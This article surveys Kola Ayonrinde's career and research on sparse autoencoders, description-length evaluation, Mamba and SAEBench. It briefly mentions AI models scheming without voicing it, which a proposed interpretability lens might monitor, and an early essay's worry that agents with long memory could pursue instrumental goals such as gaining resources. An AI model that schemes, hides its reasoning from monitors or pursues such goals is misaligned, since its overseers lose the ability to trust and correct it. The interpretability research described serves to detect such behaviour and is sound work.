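# Kola Ayonrinde: career and research in mechanistic interpretability

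## The documented career: from machine learning engineering to AI safety research

Kola Ayonrinde is a machine learning engineer and researcher who works on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding its internal causes. Ayonrinde first wrote technical explainers about language models, then moved into AI safety in 2024 through MATS (ML Alignment and Theory Scholars), a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors. By May 2025 Ayonrinde was publishing from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In 2026 Ayonrinde led a project in the Fellows Program at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

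### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A neural network computes its output in a long series of arithmetic steps, and the intermediate results are its activations. Researchers can record every activation exactly and still learn very little about how the network works, just as nobody could work out how a word processor works from a list of transistor voltages. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call interpretability a "strange science" because its objects are mathematical and fully specified, yet researchers have to study them by observation and experiment.

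Single neurons are often hard to interpret. A famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues take up the leading explanation, called superposition, that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so assigns each concept to a direction across many neurons. Such a direction, which ideally represents one concept, is called a feature.

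A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to find features. It converts the activations *x* into a longer list of feature strengths *z*, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds an approximation of *x* by adding up the few features that are active:

$$\hat{x} = b + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots$$

Each *d* is one feature's direction and *b* is a constant offset. Training penalises the gap between *x* and its reconstruction and, in the standard design, heavy use of features, which keeps the sum short. The post *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders* compares this to splitting a sound into its frequencies, and gives an example where one term of the sum is four times a "duplicate token" feature, a direction for text that repeats something already seen. For the cat-and-car neuron, a good SAE would return one feature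 for cat faces and another for car fronts, which a researcher could study separately.

Most of Ayonrinde's early research assumes that networks need this kind of unpacking, an assumption now in dispute. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its best-known evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from one image model. Ordinary improvements to the model's architecture made 99 to 100 per cent of its last layer's neurons easy to interpret, with no change in size or training data. Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis and extends it to language models. If it holds there too, researchers have less reason to train SAEs.

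### The blog and "Mamba Explained"

Ayonrinde's public writing on machine learning began on a personal blog, with long explainers in 2023 and early 2024 on mixtures of experts (networks that route each piece of input to a few specialised sub-networks), DeepSpeed (Microsoft's software for training large models across many processors) and dictionary learning, the family of methods to which SAEs belong. The dictionary-learning post appeared about a month after Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), which used an SAE to extract many interpretable features from a small language model. Ayonrinde was explaining SAEs to other engineers well before doing research on them.

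In 2024, the online AI magazine The Gradient republished one essay from the blog as *Mamba Explained*. Mamba is a language model architecture that Albert Gu and Tri Dao designed as an alternative to the transformer, which nearly all large language models use. In a transformer, every token (a word or piece of a word) can use information from every earlier token, so the computation needed for training grows with the square of the text's length, and the memory needed to generate text grows in proportion to the length. Mamba instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, called the state, and updates it with each new token.

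Ayonrinde introduces the idea with Temple Run, an iPhone game in which a runner dodges obstacles. A player who knows the current position, the speed and the nearest obstacle does not need to reread the whole screen, because only the top of it holds anything new. In the essay's notation the state *h* changes according to

$$h'(t) = \mathbf{A}h(t) + \mathbf{B}x(t)$$

where *x* is the new input, **A** governs how much of the old state survives and **B** how much of the input enters. Text arrives in separate tokens, so Ayonrinde converts the equation to steps of size Δ. At each step the new state is roughly the old state plus Δ times the rate of change that the equation gives.

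Older models of this type applied the same update to every token. Mamba's update depends on the token, so it can retain a name and ignore filler. The drawback of the saving is that once the update drops something from the state, the model cannot recover it, whereas a transformer still has access to the full text.

The essay also contains a small piece of interpretability work. In a transformer, researchers follow information from word to word through the attention mechanism. Mamba has no attention, so Ayonrinde intervened on the state instead. In the test, a standard one, a passage introduces two people, Shelby and Emma, then has one of them give an apple to somebody, and the model must supply the other's name. Ayonrinde's charts show the information travelling through the hidden state from the position of the repeated name to the final blank. Ayonrinde published this single-task demonstration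 before joining MATS.

Ayonrinde's views at the time are clearest in a short passage on AI safety. People had once expected the first artificial general intelligence to be an agent that learned by playing against itself. Ayonrinde thought language models were "inherently much safer since they aren't trained with long-term goals", and saw their rise as good news about existential risk. A footnote adds that language models understand human values but do not necessarily embody them. However, Ayonrinde argued that while few worries about agents applied to a transformer that could take in 8,000 tokens, many would apply to a system with a long memory and possible instrumental goals, which are aims, such as gaining resources, that help achieve almost any other goal.

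That was a reasonable reading of early 2024, but the reassuring half has not held up well. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models on long, multi-step tasks, and companies deploy them as agents that work for hours at a time. The warning about memory has held up better, although transformers with much longer inputs have supplied most of that memory and Mamba has supplied little. Ayonrinde's later work fits the change. In a 2026 post, Ayonrinde and Lindsey suggest using their method to watch for "unverbalised scheming" in language models, a worry that the essay had raised mainly about future agents.

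The Gradient's author note describes Ayonrinde as a research scientist and machine learning engineer "with a flair for writing". Neither the note nor the affiliations on Ayonrinde's later papers list a university, degree or employer from before 2024.

### MATS and the mentors

Ayonrinde joined the summer 2024 cohort of MATS, which offered streams in technical safety research and in governance. Fellows spent a ten-week research phase in Berkeley, California, each working on a project under a mentor established in the field. MATS's *Winter 2024* describes a cohort of 63 fellows and 20 mentors in which research managers held weekly check-ins with fellows and sent structured reports to the mentors. Fellows could then apply for an extension; 72 per cent of applicants received one, and most of those fellows continued their work in London.

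Ayonrinde's mentors were Lee Sharkey and Jan Kulveit. Kulveit leads a research group on the alignment of complex systems at Charles University in Prague. Sharkey was then at Apollo Research, a London organisation that studies deception and other dangerous behaviour in AI systems, and had helped bring SAEs into interpretability.

In a December 2022 blog post, Sharkey proposed using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to unpack the features inside a network. The tutorial *Learning Interpretable Features with Sparse Auto-Encoders* credits Sharkey with first proposing SAEs, but *An intuitive explanation of sparse autoencoders* dates the technique itself to 1997. The following year, Sharkey co-wrote the SAE paper led by Hoagy Cunningham, also a MATS fellow. MATS now counts more than a thousand citations to that paper. Sharkey's other work from the period includes a 2024 paper on training SAEs to pick out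 the features that matter for a network's output, listed in ML Anthology's *Sharkey, Lee*.

Ayonrinde had written about dictionary learning before joining the programme, and worked there under Sharkey, who had helped to start research on it. Their joint paper with Michael Pearce, *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024), appeared in October 2024 and proposes judging an SAE by how few bits its explanation takes to send. Pearce, who contributed equally with Ayonrinde, was also a MATS fellow, according to MATS's entry for Ayonrinde and colleagues. Kulveit was not a co-author. Sharkey, now a principal investigator at Goodfire, still asks prospective fellows for projects that draw on description length, and offers them one to two hours of individual meetings a week, according to MATS's *Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq*.

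A month later Ayonrinde published a paper alone, again under the MATS affiliation. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) introduces two new kinds of SAE, named by analogy with the routing schemes in mixtures of experts, one of the subjects of the old blog. The paper appeared some months after a summer research phase would have ended, which is consistent with an extension of the fellowship but does not establish one.

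### AISI and the work of 2025

The May 2025 paper with Louis Jaburi is the first to list Ayonrinde as affiliated with AISI, which tests advanced AI models for the British government and researches their risks. AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until February of that year. It also lists the paper on its own research page, under "Control". Neither the paper nor the page gives Ayonrinde's job title or starting date.

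Jaburi is Ayonrinde's main collaborator on philosophy. The paper is the first in a series called *The Strange Science of Mechanistic Interpretability*, about what an explanation of a neural network is and how researchers should tell good ones from bad. Jaburi co-wrote the first two parts. The third, which Ayonrinde wrote alone, is about teaching people the concepts that machines have learned.

SAEBench, a set of shared tests for comparing SAEs, was a much larger, experimental collaboration. It has fifteen authors, including Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind. Adam Karvonen, Can Rager, Johnny Lin, Curt Tigges and Joseph Bloom were the lead authors and contributed equally. Ayonrinde is listed tenth.

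ML Anthology's *Ayonrinde, Kola* lists five publications, but three of the entries are the compression paper under slightly different author lists. The other two are SAEBench and a solo position paper that treats interpretability as two-way communication between people and models. SAEBench appeared at ICML 2025, a leading machine learning conference and the most prominent venue on the list. The compression paper appeared at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop and the position paper at an ICLR 2025 workshop. Researchers in this field usually show early work at workshops, which have a lower standard for acceptance than the main conference. The list omits the *Strange Science* series and the solo SAE paper, so it understates how much Ayonrinde has written.

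### The Anthropic Fellows project of 2026

The most recent evidence of Ayonrinde's role is in the October *Circuits Updates* from Anthropic's interpretability team, where Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe "an Anthropic Fellows Program project led by Kola Ayonrinde". The programme supports researchers working on safety projects with mentors at Anthropic.

Jack Lindsey, the co-author, works at Anthropic. Lindsey was the corresponding author of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026), which introduced the J-lens, a method for reading the words that a language model's internal activations are disposed to produce. Ayonrinde's project built an improved version, the J++ lens. Lindsey had also worked with Ayonrinde's former mentor as one of the many co-authors of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey,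 Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field's unsolved problems. Interpretability is a small field, so a shared co-author is weak evidence about how any particular project came about.

As of October 2026, the best-supported description of Ayonrinde is leader of a project in the Anthropic Fellows Program, which is different from holding a staff post. The longer account of the J++ lens has "Anthropic" next to Lindsey's name but only a personal email address next to Ayonrinde's. Ayonrinde's present employer is not on record, and it is unclear whether the position at AISI has ended.

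### Posts on LessWrong

That longer account appeared on LessWrong, an online forum where AI safety researchers often publish work before, or instead of, submitting it to a journal or conference. Ayonrinde has five posts there, dating from the summer of 2024, during MATS, to the autumn of 2026. Two came out of the fellowship. The one that credits Sharkey and Kulveit is an earlier version of the compression paper, and a note at the top refers readers to the update. The other starts from the usual two-step procedure, in which researchers use an SAE to split activations into features and then explain the active features. This second piece appears to exist only as a post.

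The SAEBench team released its tests in a third post, before the conference paper came out. In 2025 Ayonrinde helped introduce two of the philosophy papers on LessWrong, along with a reading list, and argued that interpretability should borrow from philosophy, neuroscience and social science. For the J++ lens, unusually, the experiments are in the LessWrong post, and Anthropic's update is a summary a few paragraphs long.

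## Theory: judging an explanation by its length

Researchers usually compare SAEs by their reconstruction error and their sparsity, or L0, which is the number of features active on an input. They use low L0 as a proxy for interpretability because people can follow a description with five parts more easily than one with five hundred. *Interpretability as Compression*, which Ayonrinde wrote at MATS with Pearce and Sharkey, starts from the observation that this proxy is weak.

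L0 is a flawed measure because a bigger dictionary generally allows a lower L0 at the same error. Suppose an SAE describes a passage about a blue ball with one feature for "blue" and one for "ball". If a researcher adds a feature for "blue ball", L0 on that passage falls from two to one, even though the researcher has learned nothing new. At the limit, the dictionary holds a separate entry for every activation vector in the data. One feature is then active on each input, the reconstruction is perfect, and the explanation is a lookup table. Ayonrinde and colleagues instead judge an SAE by its description length, the number of bits needed to send its explanation.

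### The SAE as a message

To give a friend a good copy of a network's activations, a sender would transmit the feature strengths for each token and the decoder, which is the list of feature directions that turns strengths back into activations. The authors compare this to sending a program's source code together with a compiler. The decoder is sent only once, so with enough data its share of the message length per token becomes tiny, and the authors count only the strengths.

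Under the best possible code, a value that occurs with probability *p* takes log₂(1/*p*) bits, so common values are cheap and surprising ones expensive. The average cost of feature *i* is the entropy of its strengths,

$$H(p_i) = -\sum_z p_i(z)\,\log_2 p_i(z)$$

where *pᵢ(z)* is how often the feature takes the strength *z*. A yes/no feature that is present on half of all tokens costs one bit per token. One that is present on 1 per cent of tokens costs about 0.08 bits.

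A very short message is easy to produce if the copy can be bad, so the authors fix the permitted error ε first and then look for the shortest description within it:

$$\mathrm{MDL}_\varepsilon(x) = \min\, \mathrm{DL}(\mathrm{SAE}) \quad \text{where} \quad \mathrm{Loss}(x,\hat{x}) < \varepsilon$$

The method applies the minimum description length (MDL) principle, an older statistical idea that turns Occam's razor into a calculation. A researcher trains several SAEs of different widths and sparsities that all meet the error limit, rounds their feature strengths as coarsely as the limit allows, computes the entropies and keeps the SAE with the smallest total. The rule only selects among finished SAEs, and training many of them takes a lot of compute. "Interpretability as Compression" lists this as a limitation and suggests building the entropy into the training objective.

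### Why a short explanation also has to come apart

A description can be short but unreadable, like a zip file. A powerful non-linear autoencoder could compress activations further than an SAE, but the meaning of each number in its code would depend on all the others. With 25,000 features, there would be over 312 million pairs to consider, and people can hold only a few concepts in mind at once.

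The authors therefore add a second requirement, independent additivity. An explanation *e* of a set of feature strengths has this property if

$$e(z) \approx \sum_i e(z_i)$$

Under this condition, a person can understand each feature alone and then add the explanations together, as "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" add up to a big blue bouncy ball. An ordinary SAE decoder meets the condition because it simply sums directions. In experiments, the condition also lets a researcher who strengthens one feature predict the effect without studying the rest.

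Independent additivity also determines how to count the bits. If people are to understand features separately, the sender should encode them separately, so the total length is the sum of the individual lengths. Much of the rest of the paper depends on that choice.

### The GPT-2 example

If the sender does not know how often each feature occurs, a simpler formula gives an upper limit on the length:

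$$\mathrm{DL} \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

Here *D* is the number of features in the dictionary and *B* is the number of bits for one feature's strength. Each active feature takes *B* bits for its strength and log₂ *D* bits to identify it. A lower L0 shortens the message, but it requires a wider dictionary, which increases the number of bits needed to identify each active feature.

Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the formula to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using an SAE that Joseph Bloom had released. On average, 65 of the SAE's 25,000 features are active for each token. Identifying an active feature takes about 14.6 bits, and they allow 7 more to record its strength, so the message takes 65 × 21.6, or about 1,405 bits per token. Sending GPT-2's 768 raw activations at 7 bits each would take 5,376 bits.

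For the opposite extreme, a dictionary with one entry for every possible activation, Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits, but their own formula gives about 2,006. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and the SAE's training texts were 128 tokens long, so the dictionary needs 50,257¹²⁸ entries. Identifying one of them takes 128 × log₂(50,257), or about 1,999 bits, and its strength takes 7 more. Ayonrinde and colleagues multiplied by the 7 instead of adding it. When a reader of their forum post could not reproduce the number, the reply confirmed the multiplication and pointed out that even 1,999 bits is more than the SAE's 1,405. However, this makes the lookup table's message about 1.4 times as long as the SAE's rather than ten times as long.

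Even this narrower win depends on counting every possible text, and the same reader asked why the length of the text should matter. For a real dataset of a billion tokens, the lookup table needs at most a billion entries, and identifying one takes only 30 bits. By the paper's count, which ignores the decoder, the table would use 37 bits per token, far fewer than the SAE. But the table's decoder would hold a billion entries of 768 numbers, which adds 5,376 bits per token, as much as sending the raw activations. The SAE's decoder adds only about 0.13 bits per token. The case against extreme sparsity therefore holds, but only if the count includes the decoder.

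The comparison with raw activations also favours the SAE, as the authors acknowledge. Bloom's SAE recovers 93 per cent of the variance in the activations, while the comparison treats the other two messages as exact. If the message carrying the raw activations may also lose 7 per cent of the variance, Shannon's formula for normally distributed data implies that an ideal code would need at most about 1,470 bits. That is close to the SAE's 1,405, although the SAE's figure is also an upper limit and would fall if the code took account of which features are common. The example illustrates the method, but it is weak evidence that SAEs compress language model activations.

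### When splitting a feature pays

As an SAE's dictionary grows, single features tend to split into several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Some of this is useful, as when Bricken and colleagues saw a feature for mathematical terminology in a small dictionary split into separate features for subjects such as category theory in larger ones. They also found dozens of redundant features that all stood for the letter P in different contexts. Both kinds of splitting improve L0, so L0 doesn't distinguish them.

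Ayonrinde and colleagues study this with two yes/no features, A and B. One SAE has a direction for each feature and adds them when both are present. Another has three directions: A without B, B without A, and both together. The two SAEs give identical reconstructions. The second always has the lower L0, but its description length can be higher or lower, depending on how often A and B occur together.

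If A and B are each present 10 per cent of the time, they coincide 1 per cent of the time when they are independent, but might coincide 8 per cent of the time when they are closely related.

| | Together 1% of the time | Together 8% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| L0 with two features | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| L0 with three features | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Bits with two features | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| Bits with three features | 0.954 | 0.685 |
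| Bits with either, if one code covers all features jointly | 0.938 | 0.680 |

For independent features, splitting lowers L0 but lengthens the message, so description length is the more sensible measure. For the closely related pair, splitting shortens the message by more than a quarter, and a researcher could reasonably treat the combination as a concept of its own. Splitting begins to shorten the message when the two features occur together about 2.5 per cent of the time, a correlation of roughly 0.16. This is consistent with the paper's rule of thumb that splitting does not shorten the message when the correlation is below the frequency of the features, here 0.10.

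The last row of the table shows that one dictionary gives a shorter description than the other only when A and B are coded separately. A sender who coded them jointly, using the fact that one predicts the other, would need the same number of bits with either dictionary, because both carry the same information. The argument against needless splitting therefore depends on independent additivity, and a reader who doubts that people must understand features one at a time has no reason to accept it.

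### The test on handwritten digits

The paper's one experiment uses MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs of various widths on the images, most for more than a thousand passes through the data. They then compared the SAEs that reached the same mean squared error of 0.0150 on unseen images. Rounding the strength of each active feature to about 5 bits changed the error by only about 0.0001, so they counted bits at that precision.

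Narrow dictionaries needed many active features per image, and the description length rose in step with this number (L0). Their features looked like small fragments that could belong to almost any digit. Very wide dictionaries needed few active features, but these resembled whole digits memorised from the training images, and identifying them took many bits. The shortest descriptions came from dictionaries of intermediate width, whose features looked like longer pen strokes that several digits share. Description length also began to rise at about the width where dead features, which are never active, became more common, but the paper does not test this link systematically.

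Strokes are a satisfying answer because everybody already knows that people write digits with strokes, but no one knows in advance which features a language model should have. The SAEs also worked directly on images, not on a network's activations, so the experiment could not test whether the features play a causal part in a network's later computation, as Ayonrinde and colleagues expect of good features. No one rated the features for clarity either, and the abstract of the workshop version appropriately describes them only as "qualitatively more interpretable".

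A commenter on the forum post objected that one SAE might give the shorter description at a loose error limit and another at a strict one, so neither would be better overall. The authors replied that this probably happens when every feature gets the same precision, as in their method, but that they had not tested it rigorously. They suggested that researchers look for a single SAE with a built-in hierarchy, which they could read at a coarse or a fine level, instead of keeping a set of SAEs at different resolutions.

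### Features arranged in a hierarchy

All birds are animals, so a feature for "bird" can be active only when "animal" is true. A standard SAE under pressure to be sparse will tend to learn "bird" and "animal that is not a bird", because then only one of the two is ever active. The result is an awkward concept that no person would choose. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose arranging features in shallow trees instead. The sender first transmits whether "animal" is active, and only if it is does the sender transmit whether the animal is a bird. The length becomes

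$$\mathrm{DL} = H(p_A) + p_A\,H(p_{B|A})$$

where *p_A* is the frequency of animals and *p_{B|A}* the share of animals that are birds. This is shorter than the standard SAE's message for any such pair, even though L0 is higher. Independent additivity still holds at the level of the tree, since each child has only one parent and a person can read each tree separately.

For rare features, however, the hierarchy shortens the description only slightly. If animals appear on 10 per cent of tokens and half of them are birds, the standard arrangement takes 0.573 bits and the hierarchy 0.569, while L0 rises from 0.10 to 0.15. The difference in bits is so small in this case that a training method based on description length might not find the hierarchy. The authors did not build a hierarchical SAE.

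The distortion they describe does occur in SAEs. *Feature Hedging* (2025) examines a general feature and a specific one that implies it. When the dictionary has room for only one, the SAE learns the general feature with a little of the specific one mixed in, which the paper calls hedging. When there is room for both, the specific feature's direction absorbs part of the general one, and the general feature switches off whenever the specific one is active, which is the "animal that is not a bird" pattern. One proposed remedy, the Matryoshka SAE, trains nested dictionaries of increasing size, so that the smallest has to describe the data in broad terms by itself. This has the same goal as the feature trees but doesn't involve counting bits.

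### The choosing problem

On 30 October 2024 Ayonrinde published *Standard SAEs Might Be Incoherent*, which applies description length to a different problem. In the usual procedure, an SAE finds features and a language model then writes a short label for each one. This procedure rests on the assumption that a given set of activations has one correct list of active features.

Ayonrinde shows with a small example that it may not. Suppose that a dictionary contains the directions *f₁*, *f₂* and

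$$f_3 = f_2 - \alpha f_1$$

for some number α. The activation *f₁* + *f₂* is then also equal to (1 + α)*f₁* + *f₃*. Both descriptions use two features and both are exact, so neither L0 nor reconstruction error can separate them. But one explanation uses the label for *f₂* and the other uses the label for *f₃*, and unless the labelling is perfect the two can differ wildly. Asking for "the" explanation, Ayonrinde writes, is like asking for the integer that is larger than 5.

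A few minutes' search on a laptop found an example in Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. One description of an activation was entirely about symbols, and the other was about expressing inability. But α is only 0.01 in this example, so if the relation holds even approximately, *f₂* and *f₃* point in almost the same direction. In that case, two near-duplicates received unrelated labels, which is at least as much a failure of labelling as of choosing between descriptions.

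Ayonrinde proposes picking the description that takes fewer bits. With α = 3, the second description needs *f₁* at strength 4. If *f₁* usually has a strength near 1, a strength of 4 takes more bits to send because it is unusual, so the first description is better. The frequencies in this illustration are invented. In the Gemma case, the two strengths of *f₁* would be 1.00 and 1.01, which are nearly indistinguishable after rounding, so the choice would depend on how common *f₂* and *f₃* are. The post does not include that calculation.

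Two simpler methods could break the tie. One is to use the answer given by the SAE's encoder, the part that turns activations into feature strengths. Ayonrinde responds that a second encoder, trained for the same dictionary from a different random start, might give a different answer, and that there is no reason to treat the first encoder's answer as correct. The other method is to prefer the description whose strengths have the smaller sum (the L1 norm). This also picks the first description, with a sum of 2 against 5, and many SAEs are already trained with an L1 penalty. Ayonrinde objects that L1 was only a convenient substitute for L0, and that using it as a tie-breaker adds a third criterion where description length needs two. However, a footnote gives a fair argument for L1, which is that features may combine by simple addition only when their strengths are small.

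According to the post, MDL may not be the only solution, and the practical consequence for people who use SAEs is "probably nothing dramatic". Its stronger contribution is the diagnosis. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICLR, uses formal analysis to reach a related conclusion, that even an SAE with the correct dictionary and perfect reconstruction may fail to recover the underlying concepts.

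### The compression view in later research

Other researchers have worked on a larger version of the same instability, in which the dictionary changes from one training run to the next. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that everyone who publishes an SAE should report how consistent its features are across runs. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at ICML in 2026, changes the architecture and training procedure, which improves stability and lowers reconstruction error. Neither remedy uses description length, but if training can be made to produce the same dictionary every time, researchers have less need of a separate principle for choosing between dictionaries, though they may still have to choose between descriptions within it.

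The idea that understanding is a kind of compression has support from outside SAE research. In the podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (AXRP, 2025), Gross describes mechanistic interpretability as compressing explanations of large models. Gross, who had read an early draft of the MDL paper, measures this compression with mathematical proofs that a model performs at least as well as a given standard. The better researchers understand the model, the shorter the proof. This test is more demanding than counting the bits in an SAE's message, because a proof has to account for what the model does and not just reproduce its activations. A 2026 framework by Gauderis et al. also builds on minimum description length, along with rules for combining explanations of parts into explanations of wholes. It extends the approach to creative systems as well as neural networks.

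The MDL rule sets an error limit and treats SAEs with equal error as equally accurate, but Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and the same L0 while preserving different information. A simple linear predictor might recover one fact from the first and a different fact from the second. On GPT-2, Deshpande trained SAEs to protect such predictions and cut the distortion in them by 10.6 to 11.4 per cent at matched reconstruction quality. However, the new SAEs did worse on a test of tracking names in a sentence, and on another model they did not produce clearer individual concepts. Anyone judging explanations by compression therefore has to decide which errors matter before counting bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues partly anticipated this by allowing researchers to set the limit on the language model's own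 prediction error instead of squared error.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* disputes the assumption that an interpretable feature must have a meaning that people can put briefly into words, and cites the MDL paper as an example of that assumption. It proposes instead that a feature is interpretable if a person can tell the inputs that activate it from those that do not, even if the person cannot say what the activating inputs have in common. For example, someone may reliably recognise a composer's style without being able to define it.

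The criticism applies more to the paper's definitions than to its arithmetic, which counts the bits in the feature strengths and ignores the labels. A more basic problem is that description length can penalise wasteful dictionaries but cannot show whether a feature means anything to a person. A feature that is active on a random 1 per cent of tokens takes as few bits to send as one that is active on every mention of birds, provided both help the reconstruction equally. Ayonrinde and his co-authors hoped that description length would reduce the need for slow and expensive human ratings of SAEs, but those ratings measure whether features make sense to people, which the bit count leaves out. Ayonrinde's later philosophical work with Jaburi gives simplicity a smaller role, as one of several virtues of a good explanation.

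## Experiments: new autoencoders, a shared benchmark and a better lens

The compression paper offers a way to choose among trained SAEs. In November 2024, Ayonrinde proposed changing how an SAE decides which features are active on each token.

### Spending a budget of features

An SAE's encoder computes a provisional strength, or affinity, for every feature on every token. The SAE then keeps a few and sets the rest to zero. The original design keeps all the positive affinities and uses a training penalty to make them rare. TopK, a later design from OpenAI, keeps the *k* largest on each token, so every token gets the same number of features, however hard that token is to reconstruct.

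Ayonrinde treats the choice as the spending of a fixed budget. Each active feature on a token counts as one match, and a batch of tokens may have at most *M* matches in total. The SAE should keep the matches with the largest total affinity:

$$\max_S \sum_{i,j} S_{ij} Z_{ij} \quad \text{where} \quad \sum_{i,j} S_{ij} \le M$$

*Zᵢⱼ* is the affinity between token *i* and feature *j*, and *Sᵢⱼ* is 1 if the SAE keeps the match and 0 if it does not. Suppose that there are three tokens, three features and a budget of three matches:

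| | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Token 2 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Token 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

TopK allows one match per token and keeps 9, 8 and 4, which leaves feature B unused. Feature Choice allows one match per feature and keeps 9, 5 and 4, so every feature is used, but token 2 has no features. Mutual Choice is limited only by the budget, so it keeps the three largest numbers, 9, 8 and 5. This gives the highest total but leaves token 3 with no features and feature C unused.

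All three rules assume that a larger affinity matters more. This has some justification, because every feature direction has length one, so a feature's strength equals the distance it moves the reconstruction. Ayonrinde still lists the assumption as a limitation, since a weak feature may be critical in a particular context and different features may have different natural scales.

Feature Choice also needs a quota for each feature. The simplest option is to make the quotas equal, but Ayonrinde found that in SAEs released by OpenAI, a few features were active very often and most were rare. Their frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, which also describes how often words occur in English. The *i*-th most common feature has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/(*i* + 6.8), so the most common is active about 129 times as often as the thousandth. Quotas that followed this distribution did more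 than 10 per cent better than equal ones on loss recovered, a measure of how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations.

The rarest features fell below the Zipf curve. A feature that is seldom active gets few training updates, which makes it less useful and rarer still, until it is dead. Ayonrinde calls a feature "dying" if it is among the rarest quarter and active less than 60 per cent as often as the curve predicts. An extra loss then trains the dying features to reconstruct the error left by the rest of the SAE. OpenAI had used the same technique, but only on features already dead.

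### What the experiments found

Ayonrinde trained the SAEs on activations from layer 6 of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries 4 to 32 times as wide as the 768-dimensional activations. Training began with Mutual Choice and the extra losses, and an optional second phase switched to Feature Choice and dropped the extra losses. At equal sparsity, both designs recovered more of the language model's loss than TopK did.

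The SAE also shifted its feature budget between tokens as intended. It used only about ten features, well below the usual number, on the marker that opens every text, which is easy to reconstruct because it is always the same. Ayonrinde points out that an ideal SAE would need just one feature for it.

The results on dead features are harder to interpret. With about 6,000 features, 9 per cent were dead in a standard SAE and none in either TopK or Feature Choice, so Feature Choice had no advantage over TopK at that size. Ayonrinde also claims that Feature Choice has no dead features at 16 million features, where OpenAI's TopK SAE had 7 per cent, or at 34 million, where an Anthropic SAE had 64.7 per cent. However, the experiments described in the paper stop at 24,576 features, and the paper does not explain how the two far larger SAEs were trained. The batch size was 1,536 tokens. For each of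 16 million features to be active on even one token in such a batch, each token would need more than 10,000 active features on average, so training at that scale would need much larger batches.

Zero dead features is also a weaker result than it looks. If the training batch is large enough, Feature Choice forces every feature to be active in it, even one whose direction is meaningless. Ayonrinde's set-up includes an automated interpretability test, in which a language model labels the features, but the paper reports no scores from it. The experiments support a claim about reconstruction but provide little evidence about whether people can understand the features.

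Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda developed BatchTopK, which Ayonrinde acknowledges as concurrent work. It also keeps the largest affinities across a whole batch, so it is nearly the same as Mutual Choice without the loss for dying features. BatchTopK is the version that later researchers have tested.

### SAEBench

Ayonrinde's paper named the lack of agreed metrics for SAEs as a limitation, and the next project was an attempt to provide some. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. They scored them on eight evaluations:

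| Evaluation | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text from the SAE's reconstruction |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can use its own label for a feature to predict which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | How well one or a few features identify a known concept, such as sentiment |
| Feature absorption | How often a general feature is wrongly inactive because a narrower one covers the case |
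| RAVEL | Whether a change to the features can move Paris to Japan and leave its language French |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes knowledge of biology and little else |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few features stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the features for one category harms the detection of that category alone |

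Ayonrinde's recorded contribution was to explore, with Karvonen and Rager, a ninth evaluation based on description length. The published suite does not include it.

Karvonen and colleagues' main finding is that better reconstruction at a given sparsity, the usual measure, does not reliably mean better results on the other measures. With fewer than 100 active features, BatchTopK reconstructed best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing and the original ReLU design. But in the usual range of sparsity, Matryoshka, which uses nested dictionaries, did best on five of the eight evaluations: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. ReLU was generally weak, but wide ReLU SAEs with more than 200 active features were best at identifying a concept from a single feature.

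As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, most designs became worse at keeping concepts apart, while Matryoshka generally improved. The authors suspect that feature splitting caused the decline. Matryoshka's improvement fits the compression paper's argument that a hierarchy of features can be worth some loss of sparsity, although SAEBench did not measure compression. The result may depend on the language model, since Matryoshka's advantage on SCR disappeared on Pythia-160M.

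The benchmark cites Feature Choice but does not test it. It provides indirect evidence for Mutual Choice, because BatchTopK, which also uses a shared budget, came first on reconstruction. The Matryoshka SAEs, which did best overall, used the BatchTopK rule too, but their lead over plain BatchTopK came from the nesting.

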